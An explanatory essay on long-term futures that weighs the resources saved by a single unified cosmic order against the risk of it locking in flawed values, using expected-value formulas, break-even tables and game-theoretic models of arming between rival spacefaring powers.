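# Unification and the long-term future: savings from ending war against the risk of locking in flawed values

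## One power or many in a spacefaring future

If a civilisation from Earth spreads to other stars and galaxies, its settlements could form several independent powers that arm against each other, or a single order could govern them all. People who study the very long-term future disagree about which would be better. War and preparation for war use up matter and energy that could have gone to something worthwhile, and a single order could save much of it. But that order could also impose mistaken values, or one faction's goals, on everything it controls, and nobody outside it would be in a position to do better.

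According to one argument, locking in flawed values is a much greater danger than war. Powers that have finished settling their territory would probably waste a modest fraction of their resources on conflict. A unified order that fixed the wrong values for good could lose nearly everything, since every galaxy would then serve purposes of little or no worth. So even a small chance of that loss should count for more than the savings from peace. This may be right, but the waste from conflict might not be modest, and an order with flawed values might still achieve a good deal. The argument also depends on the claim that a single order brings fixed values with it, which needs a separate defence.

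A multipolar order has several powers at the highest level, none of which can overrule the rest, while a unified order has one highest authority, whatever form it takes.

### The resources at stake

Both kinds of loss come out of the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating, which means that even light sent today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and calls everything within it the affectable universe. Using a recent estimate of galaxy density, he calculates that it holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives the same limit as a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift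 measures how far expansion has stretched a galaxy's light). An older calculation in *A Map of the Universe* put the limit slightly nearer, at a redshift of 1.69, and the number of stars at about 2 × 10^21, which is within Ord's range.

The usable share of this is far less certain. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach only a tenth of the distance, and so a thousandth of the volume. About 98% of matter is either dark matter or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that it may be useless. Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas dropping matter into black holes could release 5.7% of its mass as energy, if someone solved the engineering problems. All of these figures also depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Ord notes that under some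 rival models the number of reachable galaxies has no limit, and under others the universe tears itself apart at a definite date.

With so much unknown about the total, it makes more sense to measure losses as fractions of it. A war that burns a tenth of the reachable resources burns a tenth whether there are 10^21 stars or a hundred times as many. (The uncertainty does not cancel perfectly, because the technology that decides how much a civilisation can harvest may also decide how destructive its wars are.)

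Ord uses delay to show that a loss can be large in absolute terms but tiny in relative terms. The radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light year per year, so its volume shrinks by about three parts in 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion. Each year of waiting therefore loses about three galaxies. Yet a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved what the civilisation did in each galaxy by just one part in 5 billion. A delay of 100 million years would lose about 2% of the galaxies, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. By this rough measure, a multipolar order that wasted 2% of its resources on fighting and deterrence would lose about as much as a civilisation that set out 100 million years late.

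Using fractions also lets us compare the losses from war and bad values on one scale, at least on a linear view, where twice the resources, used equally well, yield twice the value. On that view, losing a tenth of the endowment is as bad as using all of it a tenth less well. If value instead approaches a ceiling (a bounded view), a civilisation could lose most of its galaxies and still achieve most of what is worth achieving, provided it used the rest well.

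On astronomical grounds alone, a civilisation that could not decide between one power and many could put off settling space for a million years and lose one part in 5,000 of the resources it could reach. The pressure to settle sooner comes from rivals. *How to make the future better* describes how a single country or company might seize the unowned resources of the solar system, gain perhaps a billion times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight, and outgrow everyone else without using force. Whoever moves first could therefore make the choice before humanity as a whole has decided.

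### What counts as a singleton

This literature usually calls a unified order a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The first requirement is demanding, since a world government that a general could overthrow would not meet it.

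Many things could meet both conditions. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. Two others have no ruler. Sufficiently advanced cultures might all come to accept the same basic values, in which case Bostrom counts the values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in a broad sense. Or a moral code might spread by enforcing itself. If its followers favor one another and can reliably tell who complies, then once enough people have joined, the holdouts do better by joining too, and the code becomes universal. If the code prescribes enough to coordinate action across the whole society, that society is a singleton.

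A singleton can be internally diverse. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, which contains an enormous number of people pursuing their own goals, and adds that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. A machine singleton might limit itself to guaranteeing security and be almost undetectable in daily life. The argument against unification is much more convincing when applied to a dictatorship than to an order that forbids war and otherwise leaves people alone.

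A government of Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed or an alien civilisation were within reach, because it would still face rivals it could not overrule. Many singletons could also exist at once if they were too far apart to ever affect each other.

Those distances become a serious constraint at the scale of the whole endowment. Ord calculates that a ship could travel at most about 8.2 billion light years, half the radius of the affectable universe, and still send word home. Around 2 billion galaxies lie within that range. Settlers in the other 18 billion could never send a message back to Earth. Nearby groups of galaxies could exchange hundreds of messages and replies, but in about 150 billion years the expansion of the universe will cut off each group from all the rest. Only the galaxies in its own group, currently 55 including the Milky Way itself, will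 then be reachable from the Milky Way.

No capital could govern a civilization spread across galaxies by issuing orders and waiting for reports. A unified order on that scale would have to send its law out with the ships, as shared values or as machines that everyone trusts, and the law would have to hold without supervision. If the outposts could change it, the order would sooner or later break up into many powers. Unity across galaxies therefore seems to need some permanence built in from the start, which unity on one planet does not.

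Civilisations in different groups of galaxies can fight each other only before cosmic expansion isolates them. Ord expects most computation, and potentially most lives, to come afterwards, when each outpost has trillions of years to itself. Values that take hold early could govern all of that time. This gives some reason to worry more about lock-in than about war. But war could also do lasting damage, because energy used in an early war can't be recovered, and settlements within one group could keep fighting long after isolation.

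Bostrom's list of a singleton's advantages and disadvantages is an early version of this comparison. A singleton could prevent arms races, which are costly even without a war, and a race to colonise space that would use up much of what it was meant to win. It could also stop one state or clique from using a technological lead against everyone else, and steer evolution away from outcomes that nobody wants. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, and there are no rival states to put pressure on it. Some singletons would also need expensive layers of bureaucracy, and creating one by force could itself start a war.

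Bostrom doesn't estimate the size of any of these, and leaves open whether the bureaucracy would waste more than the coordination saves. A hypothetical case in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) shows how much the sizes matter. In it, small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. The expected value of the future is 99% of its full value without the government and 95% with it, so the government is the worse choice, even though the values it locks in are only slightly flawed. If the risk of extinction were 10%, the same government would be the better choice, because the expected value without it would fall to 90%.

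### Unity, uniformity and permanence

Lock-in is an event after which the range of values that powerful actors might ever hold is much narrower and very unlikely to widen. This wording follows a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) quotes as the best available. Other writers use the word more loosely. *Here Are The Pathways*, for instance, uses it to mean that some feature of the world, typically a bad one, stays stable for centuries or longer. The first definition covers cases that the second would miss. If the United States or China became the world's dominant power, its victory could narrow the range of possible futures even if its system of government might later change a great deal. The first definition also covers rulers who could change their minds at any time but never will.

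A single government is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Discussions of the subject tend to conflate three things: political unity (one highest authority), uniformity (one set of values), and permanence.

A world dictatorship is unified but may not last. The dictator might later give up power, or change views after long reflection. Bostrom wrote only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop in a particular way. Forethought is more worried, arguing that a dictator may well want to hold on to power indefinitely and need never listen to an opposing argument. Even a benign world government would lack competitors to push it into changing. These are good reasons to think that unity makes lock-in more likely, though how much more likely surely differs between a dictatorship and a federation with regular elections.

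Flawed values could also become locked in without unification. Suppose that space is defence-dominant, meaning that territory is much easier to hold than to take. Then whoever first claims a star system can keep it, and the division of the galaxies among rival powers might never change except by trade or gift. If half of those powers had worthless aims, half of the galaxies' resources would go to worthless aims indefinitely. Technology for designing new minds could have a similar effect, because each society could create successors who share its present moral opinions and so entrench them without a dictator. Refusing to unify therefore doesn't guarantee protection against lock-in, though it may preserve the chance that some of the territory ends up in better hands.

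Whether a civilization's values are uniform is also a separate question from whether one power governs it. The states of the ancient Mediterranean fought one another for centuries, yet slavery was lawful in practically all of them. When independent powers share a moral mistake like this, their rivalry exposes them to war without producing any variety of views on the point that matters. If they agreed about everything important, they would be a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition. A single order could also last forever but enforce only peace, while the people under it went on arguing and changing their minds. It is uncertain whether anyone could build such an order, but it would keep most of the savings from ending war and avoid most of the danger of locking in flawed values.

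A unified order would lose nearly everything only if it imposed one set of values, kept them in place, and had picked values that achieve almost nothing. The last condition might not be met because, as Forethought points out, a stable dictatorship could produce anything from the worst possible society to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. But the conditions are correlated, so it would be a mistake to multiply their separate probabilities together. Someone who would seize a whole civilisation to impose one set of values on it would also try to make those values permanent, and is probably bad at judging which values are good.

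## The comparison as an expected-value calculation

Nobody knows how likely a flawed lock-in is, but we can calculate how likely it would have to be to outweigh the savings from peace. If value is linear in resources, the value of a future is the share of the cosmic endowment that isn't wasted, multiplied by the good that each remaining unit achieves. A civilisation that wastes a fifth of its resources and uses the rest half as well as possible achieves 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of the best possible value.

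### The formula and its break-even points

For a multipolar order, let w be conflict waste, the expected fraction of usable resources that goes to war, deterrence and races for territory. Let m be the average value the powers get from each remaining unit of resources. Value per unit is 1 for the best use, 0 for a use no better than leaving the resources untouched, and negative for harmful uses. The expected value of the multipolar order is (1 − w)m.

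A unified order has no rivals to fight, but it must pay for police, inspectors and whatever else keeps it in power. Let c be the share of resources that this takes. Let p be the chance of flawed lock-in, r the value per unit if that happens, and g the value per unit if it doesn't. On average the order gets (1 − p)g + pr from each unit it has left, so unification is the better choice when

(1 − c)[(1 − p)g + pr] > (1 − w)m

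Bad values that become permanent among several separate powers don't count towards p. They lower m instead.

The zero point on this scale depends a little on aliens. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives roughly even odds that an alien civilisation would settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. In that case, a worthless regime would keep galaxies from aliens who might have used them better, so r would be slightly negative. Suppose that, in humanity's absence, aliens would take half of the resources and use them a tenth as well as possible, but that they would split those resources evenly with any civilisation they met. Then r is −0.025, which is too small to change much.

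To find how much risk is worth running, suppose that policing costs nothing (c = 0) and that a sound unified order makes the best use of everything (g = 1). The two orders have equal expected value when

p = [1 − (1 − w)m] / (1 − r)

If the separate powers also make perfect use of whatever they don't waste (m = 1), the break-even probability is w / (1 − r), which is the waste that unification prevents divided by the value lost in a flawed lock-in.

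| Conflict waste (w) | Value per unit among many powers (m) | Value per unit under flawed lock-in (r) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 20% | 1 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 20% | 1 | −1 | 10% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0 | 60% |

If conflict wastes 5% of the future's value and a unified order with flawed values would be worth nothing, unification is worthwhile only if the chance of locking in flawed values is below one in 20. At exactly one in 20, the expected loss is 5% with or without unification, although a divided world loses it steadily while a unified one has a small chance of losing everything. If conflict wastes 20%, the tolerable chance rises to one in five.

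If a flawed order still achieves half of what is possible, it loses half as much value as a worthless one, so people could accept a 40% chance of it instead of 20%. If it does as much harm with its resources as the best order would do good, it loses twice as much value as a worthless one, and the tolerable chance falls to 10%. If the separate powers use their resources only half as well as they could and also waste a fifth of them, they achieve 40% of what is possible. A unified order would match that if it had a 40% chance of succeeding completely and a 60% chance of achieving nothing.

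The 60% figure depends on the assumption that a sound unified order would get all the possible value from its resources, while separate powers would get only half. If the sound unified order also got half, the break-even probability would return to 20%. When g equals m and r is zero, the break-even probability equals the conflict waste, however badly everyone uses their resources. So anyone who relies on a low m to argue for unification also has to explain why one government would find better values than several would.

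Even a small policing cost can noticeably lower the break-even probability. If m and g are both 1, r is zero and conflict wastes 20%, a policing cost of 5% lowers the break-even probability from 20% to about 16%. A policing cost of 20% lowers it to zero, because the order then spends as much on keeping the peace as it saves by ending conflict.

The formula also applies to the world government in Forethought's bioweapons example. If the 1% extinction risk counts as waste and the flawed government has a value of 0.95 per unit, the break-even probability of a flaw is 0.01 / 0.05, or 20%. The flaw is certain in the example, so the world government is worse than accepting the extinction risk.

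### The dominance argument, premise by premise

Anders Sandberg, who studies what advanced civilisations could do, gives the core of the case against unification in the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*. He says a singleton might keep a civilisation from destroying itself, and that might be worth some loss of autonomy. But if its values were even subtly bad, most of the future might be lost. He advises thinking carefully about this trade-off. The stronger claim that one side dominates requires something like the following premises.

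1. Separate powers would waste only a modest share of their resources on conflict (w is small).
2. They would use the rest well (m is close to 1).
3. A unified order with flawed values would achieve almost nothing (r is close to 0).
4. The chance that unification leads to such an order is greater than the share that conflict would waste (p is greater than w).
5. Therefore unification lowers the expected value of the future.

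The conclusion follows, at least roughly, but it depends on all four claims. This is easy to miss because the claims about modest waste and near-total loss are vivid enough to seem sufficient on their own. Suppose conflict wastes 5% of the future's value and flawed lock-in loses 100%. The loss from lock-in is 20 times as large, but if it has only a 2% chance of happening, the expected loss is 2%, less than half the loss from conflict. A small chance of losing everything outweighs the savings from peace only if that chance is larger than the fraction of value peace would save.

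The comparison also depends on the value of the multipolar alternative. If nine in ten of the separate powers would have had worthless aims anyway, avoiding unification saves at most a tenth of the endowment from misuse, and conflict then wastes part of that tenth.

I think the weakest point of the argument, as usually put, is that the reasons for expecting a flawed order to achieve almost nothing are also reasons for expecting the separate powers to do badly.

 

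Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest that the value of a society may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a low score on any one makes the total low. In their toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future achieves about 3% of the possible value, and a future better than three-quarters of the others achieves only 3.4%. If value works this way, a subtly flawed singleton would lose nearly all the possible value, but so would a typical independent power, since it too would have to get all five factors right. If value is less sensitive to such flaws, the separate powers would do well, and so would most flawed singletons.

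A defender of the dominance argument therefore has to explain why several powers would do better than one, perhaps because they could trade or learn from one another's mistakes. Without such an explanation, m = 1 looks far too high. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be, and later settled on 5–10%. That range averages over all kinds of political order, so it isn't an estimate of m, but a multipolar order would have to be very unusual for m to be close to 1. The value of m could even be negative, since powers that extort concessions by threatening to create things their rivals abhor might sometimes carry out the threats, and the harm could outweigh everything else.

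### One ruler drawn from the same pool

Suppose that N powers of equal size divide the endowment, and that each has a chance a of holding good values, independently of the others. A power with good values uses its territory perfectly, and any other power achieves nothing. Let X₁ be 1 if the first power has good values and 0 if it doesn't, and so on up to X_N. The well-used share of the endowment is

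(X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N) / N

Each X has an expected value of a, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the expected share is Na / N = a.

If a single power drawn from the same pool rules everything, it uses the whole endowment well with probability a and otherwise uses none of it well. The expected share used well is again a.

Only the spread differs. If a is 0.1, a single ruler means a 10% chance of everything and a 90% chance of nothing. With a hundred powers, about ten will have good values, and the well-used share will usually fall between 4% and 16%. On a linear view this insurance is worth nothing, because only the average counts. (The average doesn't even depend on the powers being independent. If they all copied their values from one another, the expected share would still be a, and the spread would be as wide as with one ruler.)

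When the calculation includes conflict, the separate powers get (1 − w)a and the single ruler gets (1 − c)a, so unification has the higher expected value whenever policing uses fewer resources than war. If a is 0.1, war wastes 20% of resources and policing uses none, the separate powers get 0.08 and the ruler gets 0.1. The ruler in this example has a 90% chance of locking in flawed values, which is still below the break-even probability of 92%. The break-even is that high because most of the separate powers would have had bad values as well.

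On a linear view, concentrating power has two effects that cancel exactly. Forethought points out that if only a few people hold power, the correct moral views are less likely to have a representative among them. But a small group is also more likely to contain an unusually large proportion of people with those views. This considerably weakens a common worry about concentrated power, and the lock-in argument needs a further premise to show that concentrating power lowers expected value.

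Unification would lose its advantage if the ruler were even slightly less likely than the separate powers to have good values. If conflict wastes 20% and each separate power has a 10% chance of good values, the advantage disappears once the ruler's chance falls to 8%. People who seize supreme power could easily be a fifth less likely than others to have good values, so this may be the easiest way to defend the case against unification, at least where someone takes power by force. The argument applies much less to a federation that the powers join by agreement.

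Correction might also offset the losses from conflict. Suppose the single ruler's values never change, while each flawed power has some chance of reforming before it has used much of its territory. With the same figures, a chance of about 3% would make up for the whole 20% that conflict wastes. This assumes that good powers stay good. If they can also go bad, the effect depends on the net movement, which might be in either direction.

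Trade can also break the tie, even on a linear view, because resources needn't stay with whoever first held them. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models a world where most powerholders care little about distant galaxies and sell them cheaply. The buyers are a few people devoted to the right values and a few rivals who want the same galaxies for an incompatible purpose. If each kind of buyer makes up one in 10,000 of the population, a single randomly chosen ruler has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a good future, whereas a very large number of powerholders would on average put half of the distant galaxies to good use. Once there are enough powerholders that at least one is likely to be a buyer, adding more reduces the variance without raising the expected value, as it does without trade.

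Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) finds another gain in agreements to pay for things that everybody values a little but nobody would fund alone. These agreements need many powerholders and a way to stop people from letting others pay. Forethought prefers a government that can tax, with power spread widely among the people under it. A unified order could take this form, so not every benefit of having many powerholders depends on having many sovereign powers.

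### What diminishing returns change

A single ruler and many powers also stop having equal expected value if the first well-used galaxies matter more than later ones. Suppose the value of the future is the square root of the well-used share, so that using a quarter of the endowment well achieves half of the possible value. If a is still 0.1, a single ruler has a 10% chance of achieving 1 and a 90% chance of achieving 0, so the expected value is 0.1. With a great many powers, the well-used share is almost certain to be close to 0.1, which gives a value of about 0.32. If conflict wastes 20% of the endowment, the share falls to 0.08 and the value to about 0.28.

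Many powers are therefore nearly three times as good as one, even after subtracting what their wars waste. Conflict would have to waste 90% of the endowment before a single ruler was equally good. The advantage doesn't require a great many powers, since ten of them, without waste, give an expected value of about 0.25.

According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, returns would diminish like this less often than one might think. Many people who believe that value has a ceiling would apply it to the universe as a whole. The universe is probably very large and may contain many other civilisations, in which case everything that settlers from Earth do would add only a little to the total. A curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so in practice this kind of bounded view behaves like a linear one.

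The square-root example shows how quickly the effect fades. Suppose other civilisations already make good use of 100 times the resources in Earth's endowment, and value is the square root of the total put to good use. Without waste, many powers then add only about 0.2% more expected value than a single ruler. With 20% waste, they add about 20% less. The advantage of many powers depends on counting only the difference that civilisation from Earth makes, and on putting a fairly low ceiling on its value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think views of this kind have serious problems.

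Some moral views limit how much good things can count, but count bad things separately and with no comparable limit. Dividing control among many powers makes it nearly certain that somebody will create some of what is worst, as well as some of what is best. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that, on one natural version of such a view, a civilisation would miss out on most of the achievable value if it used as little as one part in 10^22 of its resources for bad ends. Someone who held that view might therefore prefer to take a chance on a single ruler.

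### Why waste has to be an average

Conflict waste (w) in the formula is an expected value, so it has to include unlikely wars as well as likely ones. Suppose there is a 90% chance that settled powers would live in an armed peace that uses up 2% of their resources, and a 10% chance of wars that destroy 80%. The most likely waste is 2%, but the average is 9.8%, which is the figure to use on a linear view. A 1% chance that war would destroy everything adds about a percentage point alone. Showing that conflict would usually waste little therefore does not show that w is small.

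Multiplying the averages of w and m can also give the wrong answer, because the two may be related. Forethought gives an example about extinction that carries over to war. The world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, it has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19% of the possible value if it survived. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and the value only 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and the value 10%. But a prevented catastrophe would probably have happened in the badly run world, so the expected value of the future saved is only 1.9%.

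Conflict destroys 3.8% of the expected value of a multipolar order, because most of the fighting happens where there is little value to lose. Reading the same percentages as waste would put the loss at a fifth. But conflict could instead do the most damage where there is the most value to lose. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral views may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to those who do. The average share of resources lost would then understate the damage.

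Ratios cause a different problem. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) compares the loss from disappointing futures with the loss from near-term catastrophe. With an 80% chance of survival and a future 10% as good as it could be, the first loss is 36 times the second. If those figures are 99% and 1%, the ratio is 9,801. MacAskill correctly remarks that the expected ratio may be larger than the median one if the extreme cases have a meaningful probability, but the expected ratio is a poor guide to choice. If the two cases above are equally likely, the average ratio is about 4,900, whereas the average loss from disappointing futures is only about 85 times the average loss from catastrophe. Likewise, to work out how many times worse lock-in is than war, one has to average each loss across the cases before dividing.

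### How far to trust the numbers

MacAskill's ratios come from a model he developed with the economist Philip Trammell, which Forethought calls the SF model. It approximates the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and F is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided. The model has almost the same structure as the calculation here, with S corresponding to 1 − w and F to m.

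The derivation first splits the future into cases where civilisation survives the century and cases where it doesn't, and drops the second group because their value is close to zero. It then splits the surviving cases by whether civilisation also lasts through later centuries, and again drops those where it doesn't. Finally, it assumes that nobody today can affect the chance of surviving those later centuries, so this chance is a constant that cancels out of every comparison. Full value is the value of a future at the 99.99th percentile, and a "near-zero" future is one within a tenth of a percentage point of zero.

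With inputs that Forethought considers reasonable, the loss from disappointing futures is between 1.9 and 9,801 times the loss from catastrophe, and Forethought settles on something like 100. It then guesses that work on the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. It calls the neglectedness figure a rough guess and the tractability figure the least certain number of all.

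This range is too wide for setting a budget, but every figure in it is above 1, so the comparison of scale has the same result throughout. The comparison between unity and many powers is much less stable. With a 10% chance of a worthless lock-in and m and g both equal to 1, unification is a mistake if conflict wastes 5% and clearly better if it wastes 20%. Nobody can claim to know the waste from wars between star systems to within a factor of four. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying what two people disagree about than for deciding whether to unify.

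More elaborate models also depend on guesses. Forethought's work on moral diversity concludes that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, but warns that the answer is very sensitive to guesses. One is the share of people who would devote themselves to the right values after reflection, which it puts anywhere from one in four to one in a million. Another is whether a single malicious powerholder could destroy everything. If one could, then in the model where most people sell their distant galaxies, the benefit of adding powerholders stops at about 10,000 instead of levelling off at around a million.

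Some people will object to the method itself, because combining a linear view with expected values favours gambles with a tiny chance of a very good outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed utopia confined to the solar system with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On the linear view, the gamble is far better. Accepting a ruler with a 90% chance of bad values to gain two percentage points of expected value is a milder case of the same reasoning. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to give up some expected value for safety has a reason to favour several powers that doesn't depend on diminishing returns, trade or the character of rulers.

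The expected value of the future may not even exist. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution with no defined average, like the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so thick that the average of its samples never settles on a value, however many are drawn. If so, someone who ranks options only by their expected total value has to conclude that no real option is better than any other.

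The formula here avoids the problem by measuring everything as a fraction of the best use of a finite endowment, so the value of good outcomes can't grow without limit. But the best use of resources might be ten times as good as an ordinary use, or ten billion times, depending on which moral theory is true. Forethought points out that if ordinary uses are given the same value on every theory, the extreme theories can dominate the average, and the average may again be undefined. Setting the best use to 1 on every theory prevents this, but it assumes that the stakes are equally high whichever theory is true.

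## What war and deterrence would cost settled powers

The waste from conflict is easiest to estimate for powers that have finished claiming territory, when each holds its own star systems or galaxies and mainly wants to keep them. Such powers could still lose resources in four ways. War destroys things. Weapons use up matter and energy even if nobody fires them. Fear of attack leads powers to build habitats, computers and power stations less efficiently. And rivals who distrust each other miss chances to trade.

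Economists often separate the cost of arming from the cost of destruction. *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* (Chang and Luo, 2017) counts arms build-ups as a direct cost of conflict and destruction as an indirect one. Powers spend resources on weapons and precautions even in peacetime, so they could avoid war for a billion years and still waste much of what they own. Lost trade is harder to place in the expected-value formula. It raises w if it leaves the powers with fewer usable resources, and it lowers m if it stops them from swapping territory in ways that both think would improve the world.

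### What armies cost on Earth

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) estimates that states spent $2,887 billion on their armed forces in 2025. That was 2.5% of world output, up from 2.4% in 2024. The United States spent 3.1% of its output, China about 1.7%, Russia about 7.5% and Ukraine about 40%.

If conflict waste in space were also 2.5%, the case for unification would be weak. Even a one in 40 chance of flawed lock-in would cancel the savings, if a flawed order were worthless and there were no other difference between one power and many. But the figure is a poor guide to space. It covers budgets and leaves out everything that war destroys, and it averages a few countries at war with many at peace. It also depends on politics, not only technology. Germany spent 1.1% of its output on its armed forces in 2016 and 2.3% in 2025, mostly because it had become more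 afraid of Russia. And the figure measures money, much of which goes on wages, so it is weak evidence of how much matter and energy a war between stars would consume.

Unification could not recover all of this spending either. SIPRI links Nigeria's 55% increase in military spending in 2025 partly to insurgencies, and Somalia's spending over the past decade to its fight against the armed group al-Shabab. A world government would have insurgents too. If it kept forces that cost 1% of output, it would save 1.5% of output rather than 2.5%, not counting the savings from any wars it prevented.

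### Why rational powers would usually settle

Fighting destroys value, so both sides in a war would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory the war produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why they so often fail to reach such an agreement.

His example has two states bargaining over $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, suppose the first state would win with probability q, and war would cost it k₁ and its rival k₂, as fractions of what is at stake. If neither likes risk for its own sake, both prefer peace when the first state's share is between q − k₁ and q + k₂.

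That range is as wide as the two costs added together. The more ruinous a war would be, the more settlements both sides would prefer to fighting, which is encouraging for powers that could devastate each other's galaxies.

States might still fail to agree. Each knows more about its own strength and resolve than its rival does, and each can gain by exaggerating them, so neither can take the other's word. If both states in the example were certain of winning, each would demand at least $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Even without certainty, a deal becomes impossible once each puts its own chance of victory above 70%.

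Powers may also be unable to commit to a deal. A declining state might attack a rising one because the rising state can't guarantee that it won't demand more once it is stronger. The same problem arises when striking first brings an advantage, or when the territory on offer would make its new owner more powerful.

States may also fight over something that seems impossible to divide, such as the Spanish throne in the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon finds this explanation the least convincing, because states can pay each other or link one dispute to another. Mafia families have even used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem. Two claimants to a throne could draw lots, with each having the same chance of winning as in a war, and avoid the losses from fighting if each could trust the other to accept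 losing.

Once every power has reached the limits of technology, none has much reason to fear that a rival will overtake it, so one common motive for war should fade. But distance makes other causes of war worse. Because news takes 2.5 million years to travel between the Andromeda galaxy and the Milky Way, powers in the two galaxies would know little about each other's current strength, and either could break a promise millions of years before the other found out.

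### Arms without war

Powers that always settle may still need weapons. Fearon explains why in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018). Arms that deter an attack also make peace less valuable to the state that pays for them, because it can't spend those resources on anything else. A state that gets less out of peace is more tempted to attack, so its rival has to arm further. This can happen even if both states are certain of each other's intentions.

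Suppose two equal and very patient powers each receive one unit of resources a year and spend 0.1 of it on arms, so peace is worth 0.9 a year to each. A power that conquered the other would receive two units a year and no longer need arms. If the war did lasting damage worth 0.2 a year, the winner would have 1.8. Attacking is therefore better than peace if the chance of success is above 0.9 / 1.8, or 50%. If both powers spend 0.3 on arms, peace is worth only 0.7, and attacking is better at any chance above 39%.

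Two settled powers would both gain if they disarmed together, but neither could safely go first. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) describes how peace can be expensive enough to give the two sides a reason to fight. War is destructive and ends trade between them, but it makes the winner's gains permanent and removes the need for arms. A peaceful settlement preserves trade, but the two sides have to stay armed and keep renegotiating it under the threat of war.

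### How much effort goes into arms

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, studied rivals who can seize one another's resources and must choose between producing and fighting. A simple model in this style has two equal powers with one unit of effort each. The first puts a share s₁ into arms and the rest into production, and the second does the same with s₂. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, which they divide according to their arms. The first power's portion is

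s₁^d / (s₁^d + s₂^d)

The exponent d measures how much an advantage in arms affects the outcome. When d is 1, a power with twice its rival's arms takes two-thirds of the pool. When d is 0.1, it takes only about 52%. The two powers can't both stay unarmed, because either could then capture the whole pool with even the smallest force.

The first power's income is its portion multiplied by the size of the pool, which is 2 − s₁ − s₂. Extra effort put into arms increases the portion but shrinks the pool, so the power stops adding arms when the proportional gain equals the proportional loss:

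(d / s₁) × (1 − portion) = 1 / (2 − s₁ − s₂)

Equal powers choose the same share s and each get half of the pool. The condition becomes d / 2s = 1 / (2 − 2s), which gives

s = d / (1 + d)

| Decisiveness of arms (d) | Portion won with twice the rival's arms | Share of effort spent on arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 54% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |

At d = 1, the powers waste half of their effort without fighting, and each gets the same half of the pool it would have had if neither had armed.

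For this formula to produce the 2.5% that states spend today, d would have to be about 0.026, and doubling one's arms would then be almost useless. A more likely explanation is that most of what countries produce isn't up for grabs. If the two powers contest only a fraction f of their output and hold the rest securely, the same reasoning gives

s = fd / (2 − f + fd)

If d is 1 and only a tenth of output is contested, the share of output spent on arms is 5% instead of 50%. So settled powers' spending on arms depends at least as much on how secure their territory is as on how decisive their weapons are.

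More powers can make the waste much worse. If n equal powers all fight over one pool, each spends d(n − 1) / [1 + d(n − 1)] of its effort on arms. With ten powers that is 47%, even when d is only 0.1. The share would probably be lower in space, where each power would mostly worry about its neighbours.

In a fuller version of Hirshleifer's model, which Heley (2022) restates in *The Paradox of Power*, economic dependence doesn't lead equal powers to arm less. Each side's work can make the other's more productive, as it does between trading partners, but when the two powers are equal this effect drops out, and they still spend d / (1 + d). The model doesn't include a war that cuts off trade, so it leaves out one reason trading partners might keep the peace.

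The result also relies on the assumption that the outcome of a war depends on the ratio of the two arsenals. Hirshleifer pointed out in an earlier note that this is one of two main families of contest. In the other, the outcome depends on the difference between the arsenals, so an unarmed power still gets something, and both powers can do without arms if arms have little enough effect. It's unclear which family fits real wars better. The overview *Economics of Conflict* reported that there were no known empirical estimates, at the time, of how arms translate into success.

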